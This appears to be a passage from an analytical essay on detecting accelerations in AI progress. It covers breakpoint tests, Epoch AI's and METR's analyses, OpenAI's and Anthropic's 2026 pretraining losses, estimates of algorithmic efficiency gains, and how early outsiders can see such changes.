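Here n is the number of models, k is the number of fitted constants and RSS is the sum of the squared distances from the line. The fit with the lower value is better. With 12 models, adding a second slope and a break date raises the penalty by 2 ln 12, or about 5. The break is worth including only if it reduces RSS by at least 34%.

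Predicting data that the analyst left out of the fit is a stricter comparison. Epoch AI used it in its April 2026 report, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which tested four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, at a 50% success rate
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a single straight line, two lines with a break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that bend upwards continuously. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later scores, added one more observation and repeated the process. It decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. To see whether the ranking depended on a few models, it left out individual observations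 and ranked the curves again.

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models began with a sudden jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But some continuously bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI didn't give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

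WeirdML V2 may be the exception for two reasons. It allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't made a focus of reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

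Separating models by type, rather than searching for a date, keeps the analyst from picking the date that makes the bend look largest. But Epoch AI chose this division already knowing that reasoning models had done well, so the choice wasn't independent of the data. The study also doesn't establish the cause, since none of the four measures adjusts for training or inference compute.

### How quickly a simulation detected a doubling

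Nobody can measure a test's false-alarm rate from real history, because nobody knows for certain when progress changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore tried its method on simulated data. The simulated models' capability rose linearly and then, in some runs, suddenly began rising two, four or eight times as fast. Benchmarks became harder at a steady rate throughout.

The paper's example settings use 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. The researchers score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discard scores below 5% or above 95%. They estimate every model's capability from the remaining scores alone, then fit two connected lines to the most capable models, estimating the breakpoint as part of the fit. They count an acceleration if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a set threshold.

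When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories with steady progress, on average. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the test caught all of them, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The researchers recommend using the method together with other evidence to decide what to investigate.

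On real data, the method put a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. The paper's threshold was 2, so the method did not flag this acceleration. A slightly lower threshold would have caught it but would also have produced more false alarms. Publishing the ratio and its uncertainty makes more sense than publishing only a pass or a fail.

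The simulation tracked capability over time but did not include training compute. In practice, an alarm of this kind could come from larger training runs, and the risk is greatest in the first few months. By the paper's estimates, the frontier index rises by about 0.55 units a year, and multiplying compute by F adds 0.168 × ln F. Compute would have to grow about 130-fold to double the pace on its own for a full year, which isn't plausible. Over three months, though, one model with 3.4 times its predecessor's compute, instead of the usual 1.5 times, would be enough to double the pace.

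Before attributing a break to algorithms, the analyst has to remove the effect of compute from each score and rerun the test on A. Detecting a break this way will take longer than the two to three months in the simulation. The noise in the paper's example settings equals one to two months of ordinary progress, whereas a scatter of 0.4 in log A equals about six months of progress at sixfold a year. In addition, far fewer models have usable compute estimates than benchmark scores.

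### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic adapted this method to monitor its own progress. It keeps only models that set a new company record on its internal index, fits two lines, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

Anthropic applied the test to Claude Mythos Preview with the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models in turn. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's method, lists the slopes:

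| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later one more than doubles when the breakpoint moves to Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Over such a short gap, an error of 2 points in either score changes the slope by 12 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.8. The ratio of 4.28 is therefore much less reliable than the other two, although it is the most likely to attract attention.

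A one-off step can also produce a high ratio. Suppose that scores normally rise by 15 points a year and a new method adds 6 points once. A model that uses the method, released two months after the last model without it, would score 8.5 points higher, which is a rate of 51 points a year and a ratio of 3.4. If progress then continues at its old pace, the ratio measured from the same starting point falls to 1.4 after a year and 1.13 after three. If the rate of progress had doubled permanently, the ratio would stay at 2.

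In April, Anthropic had cautioned that it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue. By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had concluded that the later models pointed to a single upward shift of the whole trend line. Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend by about the same margin as other recent models in its class, whereas a lasting acceleration would have made the margin grow.

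Measuring a new model's surplus over a fixed trend line avoids having to choose a breakpoint for it. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's use of this method, with a line through eight Anthropic models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead, and Claude Opus 4.7 was 1 point above it. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower, so the slope ratio excluded it. The surplus calculation can include it, and its small surplus is evidence that not every new Anthropic model had left the old trend.

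Neither calculation adjusts for compute. Anthropic says that the slope ratio shows that its capabilities began rising faster but not why.

### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

Random scatter gives almost any series a stretch that looks steeper than the rest. If an analyst finds that stretch by eye, puts the breakpoint there and applies an ordinary significance test, the result will look stronger than it is, because the test assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. Using a computer to try every possible date and keep the best one causes the same problem.

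The analyst can correct for this by generating several thousand series with no break, using the real release dates and the usual scatter, and running the same breakpoint search on each. If 30% of these series produce a slope ratio as high as the real one, the real result is unremarkable. It also helps to refit the trend with a few models left out at a time, because a break that moves by many months when one model is removed is weak evidence about what caused it.

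For each earlier release, Anthropic refitted the index using only the data available at the time and checked whether that model would also have seemed to break the trend. If many had, the result for Mythos Preview would have meant little. This is a good safeguard, but a short history limits what it can prove. With eight earlier releases, the newest model has a one in nine chance of being the most extreme even if nothing has changed.

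Testing many measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, four tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. A simple correction is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which gives 1.25% for each of four tests. The analyst should also publish the measures that showed no break, as Epoch AI did with WeirdML V2.

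Agreement between measures can also be misleading. The ECI and Epoch AI's mathematics index share benchmarks, and all four measures in the study cover many of the same models. If an unusually strong model raises three of the measures, that is closer to one piece of evidence than three.

### Matching the pattern to a cause

After an alarm, the easiest check is often to look at the next releases. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases after Mythos Preview were also above the trend. Todd thought Mythos Preview's lead was most likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was much larger. Checking individual fields can also help, since Epoch AI found an especially large lead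 on cybersecurity tests.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rises faster, but A stays on trend | Larger training runs | Confirm the compute estimates with a second method |
| One model has a high A, and the next ones return to the trend | Chance, a compute error or contamination | Recalculate the model's compute and test it on new questions |
| Only one company's models have a high A | A private advance, catching up with rivals or a shared compute error | Compare the company with the best models elsewhere and obtain its actual compute figures |
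| A steps up, then grows at the old rate | A single advance, or a one-off increase in inference compute | Compare old and new models at several equal inference budgets |
| The surplus keeps growing | Faster research, or a method that gains more at larger scale | Train small models with the new method and see whether its advantage shrinks |
| A rises in one field only | A specialised advance, or training aimed at the tests | Use unfamiliar tests of the same skill |
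| A rises only among small models | Distillation, or an advance that works best at small scale | Repeat the analysis without distilled models |

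## Worked case: the acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, internal figures from two leading AI companies became public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Progress appears to have sped up at both companies. But OpenAI released no compute figures with its losses, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can estimate the efficiency multiplier A only within a very wide range.

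### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's series covers 13 base models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected lines to the series, leaving out one internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts it at between four and ten.

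The loss fell by an average of 0.022 a year, but unevenly. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-5.2 then differed little from GPT-4, though it came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better, but it was a larger model. The loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. So OpenAI's loss had dropped quickly once before, and the flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 needs explaining as much as the drop that followed.

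Some of that flatness could come from the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, if OpenAI's series doesn't correct for it. Suppose the newer tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure) from OpenAI's test code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's tokenizer. The improvement between the two models would be 0.051 instead of 0.006, and the speed-up in 2026 would be smaller than it looks. The tokenizer change can't have caused the break itself, though, because it happened in 2024.

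### What the fall is worth in compute

With a floor E and an exponent a, the scaling law gives

growth in effective compute = ((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/a)

For the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, a floor of 0.3 and an exponent of 0.10 give a factor of (0.61/0.46)^10, or about 17. Ten times as much compute removes 21% of the avoidable loss with an exponent of 0.10 and 29% with an exponent of 0.15. OpenAI hasn't published the floor or the exponent for its test code, so the table's values for both are assumptions. The last two columns each apply one of METR's two rates for a year, starting from a loss of 0.90.

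| Floor | Exponent | Fall from 0.91 to 0.76 | One year at the old rate | One year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 7-fold | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 17-fold | 1.5-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 21-fold | 1.5-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 95-fold | 1.8-fold | 140-fold |

The same fall in loss could therefore represent 7 times as much effective compute or 95 times as much, and even that range may be too narrow. Pachocki expects further new abilities when OpenAI reaches a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, so he must think the floor is lower than that. But the floor could still be 0.65, in which case the fall would represent between 310 and 5,400 times as much effective compute.

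The 2026 acceleration is dramatic compared with OpenAI's own past, but it may not be a break from the industry's usual growth. Pretraining methods normally improve about 2.8-fold a year, and the largest training runs grow about fivefold, so effective compute should rise about 14-fold a year. In every row of the table, OpenAI's effective compute rose less than twofold a year before the break and between 7- and 140-fold a year afterwards, a range that includes 14. On these assumptions, 2026 may have been a normal year for pretraining at OpenAI after several very slow ones. The 14-fold figure is rough, since the fivefold growth includes compute for reinforcement learning and the 2.8-fold estimate comes from older models tested on ordinary text.

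The speed-up depends less on the assumptions than the gain does, because comparing the two periods cancels out the exponent. Effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, grew about eight times as fast after the break as before it with a floor of 0.3, and about nine times as fast with a floor of 0.5.

OpenAI's compute figures would show how much of this came from better methods. Suppose that effective compute rose 20-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If pretraining compute also rose 20-fold, the methods did not improve. If it rose sevenfold, A rose 2.9-fold, which is about a year of ordinary progress. If it only doubled, A rose tenfold, and OpenAI made a major advance. The 20-fold figure would also need checking. OpenAI could do this by training a few small models with a single recipe to measure the floor and the exponent.

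### Why the loss began to fall faster

OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This explanation doesn't settle whether there was an algorithmic advance, because it credits research and compute together, and A is meant to separate their effects.

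In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a more specific account. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used its accumulated computing capacity for several larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date is very close to the break in METR's fit. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, and five or six passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, so there was enough time.

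Two years of ordinary progress in methods, at 2.8-fold a year, would raise effective compute about 8-fold. If the first runs to use those methods were also three times as large as before (an invented figure), the total rise would be about 24-fold. That would be enough to account for the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76 in three of the table's four rows.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It does rest partly on guesses about which model solved which problem and on one executive's description of the company's own work. If it is right, a test on released models would detect a real rise in A, but the analyst would be wrong to conclude that researchers had suddenly started making discoveries faster. The loss should also return to a slower decline once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI has permanently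 accelerated pretraining research, the fast decline should continue, at least until the loss gets close to its floor.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, given that OpenAI has only a small amount of test data. A small sample makes the losses noisier, but much of that noise cancels out when models are compared, because they are all tested on the same data. A change in the training data would be a bigger problem. If the 2026 models were trained on far more code than their predecessors, their loss on code would improve more than their general ability.

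Microsoft's MAI-2 Base offers a limited check on this. Its loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test is close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model, according to Mustafa Suleyman, so another company's training can also produce a loss that low. But Microsoft may have increased the amount of code in its training data as well. The mathematical results are better evidence of a real improvement because they don't depend on the test code. However, they can't confirm that the loss fell seven times faster.

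### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people and says METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. They interviewed about 15 employees. According to the extracts Mowshowitz quotes, they also saw scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, headcount, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore has its own version of the measure that outsiders are trying to estimate.

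METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

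The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The timing of reasoning models could also contribute, because other companies, above all OpenAI, had already sped up during the baseline period, which made the baseline rate for the whole industry faster.

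Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations in METR's report. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the rate measured in those years, a speed-up of 1.9 falls to 1.6.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR reviewed public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

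### From the index to algorithmic efficiency

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the most useful finding for anyone trying to detect an algorithmic advance, and its consequence is easy to work out. Let c be the yearly growth of compute and a the yearly growth of A, both in orders of magnitude. If the index rises in a straight line with their sum and then speeds up 1.9-fold while c stays the same, the new growth of A is

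a′ = 1.9 × (a + c) − c = 1.9a + 0.9c

Better methods then have to produce the entire speed-up, so A's growth must accelerate by at least as much as the index. The next table assumes that Anthropic's efficiency used to improve sixfold a year and that its compute has grown fivefold a year throughout. Both rates are estimates for the industry, not figures from Anthropic.

| Speed-up of the index | Yearly growth of effective compute | Yearly growth of A |
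|---|---|---|
| None | 30-fold | 6-fold |
| 1.3 | 83-fold | 17-fold |
| 1.4 | 117-fold | 23-fold |
| 1.9 | 640-fold | 130-fold |
| 3 | 27,000-fold | 5,400-fold |

Training methods seem unlikely to have improved 130-fold in a year, let alone 5,400-fold. Anthropic's compute may have grown more slowly than fivefold, which would reduce these figures. The straight-line relation between the index and the logarithm of compute may also not hold for the newest models. A also includes gains from anything other than the amount of training compute, such as longer reasoning at test time or training aimed at the benchmarks. METR had some way to check for longer reasoning, because it saw how much Anthropic's agents spent on sample tasks.

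There is other evidence that methods mattered. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus said, in a personal capacity, that a very large part of the acceleration appears to come from gains in compute efficiency rather than more compute. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A roadmap would be most useful if it described techniques or ways of working that a competitor could copy. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, which could be true of almost anything about training.

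Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the full report, which is about 100 pages long, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Access to the full report might therefore not give outsiders a single value of A, but it would let them check the claim about compute.

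### Mythos Preview and the slope after it

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, which rose by 13.6 points a year. If that trend reflects a 30-fold yearly rise in effective compute, the lead corresponds to about 4.3 times the expected effective compute (30^(5.8/13.6)).

A training run 4.3 times larger than the trend predicts could therefore explain the whole jump. Outside guesses for the model's training compute differ by more than a factor of 4.3, and its high price suggests a larger model. The jump alone is poor evidence of an algorithmic advance, even though it was the most noticeable change in Anthropic's series.

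Later models are more informative because, after a single step, the slope ratio should shrink as more models come out. Instead, the published estimates rose. Mowshowitz gives them as at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 in METR's report. The first estimate may use a different method, but METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. In September, Anthropic had still interpreted its results as a single upward shift.

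The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. They add less independent evidence than three new models usually would. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and infers that each shares its pretraining with one of them. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

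dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph in several ways, since a trend line can make readers see a pattern that the points barely support. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to give Anthropic's researchers time to benefit from the new model, the ratio becomes 1.69. METR's results are evidence against a jump with no later change in slope, but not against a combination of the two.

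Whether Mythos Preview belongs on a separate line depends on training compute figures that nobody outside Anthropic can check. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but scored lower, so dprkay reasons that if better methods explain Mythos Preview's high score, Anthropic must have used unusually little compute for Opus 4.7. If Mythos Preview instead had more compute, its score could have jumped without any lasting change in how quickly Anthropic's training runs were growing. METR's statement about compute might then apply only to the change in slope.

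The Opus models also show how a temporary effect can resemble a lasting acceleration. With the Mythos models excluded, dprkay's line for recent models rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross, so one of the slopes has to change. An obvious explanation is that Anthropic began training Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models, which would make Opus catch up quickly and then slow down. dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation, because Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

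dprkay's own conclusion is that Anthropic is now improving about twice as fast as before, but that the speed-up was more like 1.5-fold for much of 2026. This would mean that the rate itself has been increasing. The error bars are large enough, as dprkay acknowledges, for the pattern to be noise that happens to match what people expected to see.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and without AI's help the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

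A better algorithm raises A whether a person or a model thought of it, so the index and the compute data can't be used to tell which of them did. METR had to rely on other evidence, including interviews and surveys. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

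Some of Anthropic's employees preferred other explanations. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, by dprkay's count, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, offers another explanation in a comment added after METR's report. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If coding agents had given the whole field a second boost, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the later acceleration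 may also be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which would have reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

The timing is a problem for this idea, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025. In the figures from IT之家, it beat its predecessor on the index at almost the same pretraining loss. So Anthropic was gaining from reasoning training well before October 2025, though perhaps not yet on a large scale. But METR's finding about compute doesn't refute nostalgebraist, because total training compute could have stayed on trend while Anthropic moved more of it to reinforcement learning (RL). If nostalgebraist is right, not all of the gain is an improvement in training efficiency, because Epoch AI found that heavier RL came with more inference compute.

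METR and nostalgebraist may both be partly right. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could account for most of it a year later. The two causes imply different future trends. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress was roughly linear after its break, so if Anthropic is undergoing a delayed version of the same change, its progress should also be linear, but faster than before. If better models keep making research faster, progress should continue to accelerate.

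*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues from OpenAI's data that METR has overestimated AI's contribution. Researchers at OpenAI were using about ten times as many tokens as in July 2026, and each contributor was changing far more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI's data should have shown a similar benefit from AI.

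This is a fair reason to doubt that using more tokens means faster progress, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic. Experiments need computing capacity, and AI could help researchers choose better experiments without increasing their number. OpenAI's loss was also falling quickly at the time, so rapid improvement is evidently possible with a flat count of experiments.

### Anthropic's losses and the missing break in the indexes

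On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own pretraining losses. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept declining.

This comparison supports gw's account of OpenAI. The bend is sharper for OpenAI, whose pretraining had stalled, which is what a backlog would produce. If a general acceleration in pretraining research were the only cause, both companies should show a sharp bend. Because Anthropic's losses come from different data, the comparison also makes it less likely that OpenAI's break is purely an artefact, but it can't show whose models predict text better.

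Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index has a break to match the one in OpenAI's losses, as Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR point out in a note of 5 December described by Techkoll. They suggest that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to reason in steps, as well as in how well they predict text. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of output tokens before 2026 and more from better text prediction afterwards.

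Suppose that an index used to rise by 14 points a year, all from better use of output tokens. If better token use then contributes 7 points a year and pretraining contributes another 7, the loss starts to fall steeply while the index still rises by 14 points a year. OpenAI would have changed the source of its progress but not the overall rate. METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

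For OpenAI, an analyst should report a probable break in the pretraining trend but not a major algorithmic advance. Less than a year of data is too little to distinguish a one-off catch-up from a lasting increase in the rate, and ordinary growth in compute and methods could produce a fall as large as the one observed. A catch-up is the more likely explanation because the preceding years were flat and the indexes show no break.

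The case for an algorithmic cause is stronger at Anthropic. A single step at Mythos Preview no longer fits the data well, and the rate has probably increased, whether or not there was also a step. METR's finding that compute growth did not accelerate suggests better methods, broadly defined to include data, reinforcement learning and the use of inference compute. Anthropic's losses suggest that pretraining contributed something, but they don't show how much. Yearly values of A for pretraining and for reinforcement learning would answer many of the remaining questions, and Anthropic showed METR its historical data on both.

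## How early the warning comes and what it misses

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate from their fit that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026. Outsiders learned of this only nine months later, when OpenAI published its losses on 22 November. OpenAI had the figures all along, so how early the warning comes depends heavily on who is measuring.

### From the first experiment to the alarm

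An algorithmic advance usually begins in small experiments. A developer with a scaling ladder can estimate A within weeks, but the idea may take much longer to reach a large model. Greg Brockman's description of Spud suggests that up to two years passed before OpenAI used some of its ideas in a large run. The run then takes three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, but it can be quicker. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft pretrained MAI-2 Base in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

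Companies often use a new model internally before they release it. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, although test scores for Mythos Preview became public in April. The internal models in METR's November report had finished training roughly one to four months earlier.

The lengths in this table are rough estimates, based on these cases where possible.

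| Stage | Length | What the developer can see | What an embedded evaluator can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Weeks to two years | Old and new recipes compared at several scales | The same, if the company shares it | Nothing, unless somebody publishes |
| Large training run | 1–4 months | Compute used, and loss compared with the forecast | The same, if the company shares it | Usually nothing |
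| Internal use | 0–4 months | All test scores and any effect on research | Test scores, and interviews with staff | Only what the company announces |
| Release | A day | Everything above | Everything above | The company's scores, the price and sometimes the model's size |
| Outside testing | Days to two months | Independent scores | Independent scores | Independent scores and a rough compute estimate |
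| Detection | One model for a huge jump, otherwise six months or more | A from exact compute | A from exact compute | A from estimated compute |

Outsiders wait one to ten months from the start of the large run for scores they can test. If the gain is too small to stand out in a single model, they also have to wait for more releases.

Detecting a real acceleration has taken much longer than the two to three months in the simulation by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024 using data that run to at least November 2025, a gap of 19 months. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because an analyst can date an acceleration only after several later models have come out.

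Holding a model back also makes its efficiency gain look smaller. Suppose efficiency normally improves sixfold a year and a company waits four months before releasing a model. An analyst who goes by the release date will expect A to be 1.8 times as high as an analyst who goes by the end of training, so the model's surplus shrinks by that factor. Using the date training ended would solve this, but outsiders rarely know it. Tech Trenches points out that when Anthropic decided to move its next pretraining run from November to January, nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

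An embedded evaluator can learn much more, and sooner. METR saw Anthropic's training compute and its scores for unreleased models. It also saw forecasts of future models' results, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report. But METR began work in August 2026, ten months after the start of the faster period it identified, so a permanent evaluator could have noticed the change much earlier.

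The private version of a company's report can also give a different impression from the public one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's leading indicators.

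### Advances that the measure misses

Some methods become valuable only in large runs, so even the developer may discover their value late. METR (2026) notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it can accurately judge a pretraining algorithm at frontier scale.

A company can also use an advance to reduce training compute instead of making a better model. If it finds a method with A = 4, it could train with its usual compute and set a record, or use a quarter of the compute and match its previous model. Both models would be equally efficient, but the second would have an unremarkable score, and an analysis limited to record-setting models would leave it out. Unless the company publishes its training compute, outsiders may see only a lower price, which could also come from cheaper chips or smaller profits. Exame reports a claim by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's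 chief executive, that the company's MAI-Code-1-Flash matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. The lower cost could come from more efficient training, a smaller model or specialisation in those tasks.

An index can't detect an ability that none of its benchmarks test. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Loss would show that pretraining had improved, but not which abilities had appeared. Existing tests can also be too easy to measure the strongest models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, because METR had few longer tasks. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, rose from about 20% to saturation in 15 months.

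Outsiders can learn about unreleased models only if the company discloses them. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts in December included internal models from August, September and November, so the newest was at most about five weeks old. That delay is unusually short, but no rule required Anthropic to publish so soon, and it could stop publishing at any time.

The hardest advance to detect is a burst of research progress that nobody has yet used in a large model. METR calls capability trends "intrinsically a lagging metric" for this reason. Suppose that pretraining efficiency normally improves 2.8-fold a year and AI makes the research ten times as fast. In three months, researchers would make two and a half years of ordinary progress, a 13-fold gain. If a company's large training run had already started with the old methods, its loss and scores wouldn't change, and the whole gain would appear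 in the next run.

Pachocki thinks such a burst is conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems very suddenly, and he argues that progress in pretraining research could be just as sudden, although it depends more on experiments. Improvements in reinforcement learning could become visible sooner, because developers can apply them to a base model they already have.

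### The NanoGPT speedrun as an earlier signal

Small public contests can reveal research progress before it reaches large models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 on public web text as quickly as they can. The original model had 124 million parameters. The contest resembles the fixed-score method, but it measures training time instead of FLOP.

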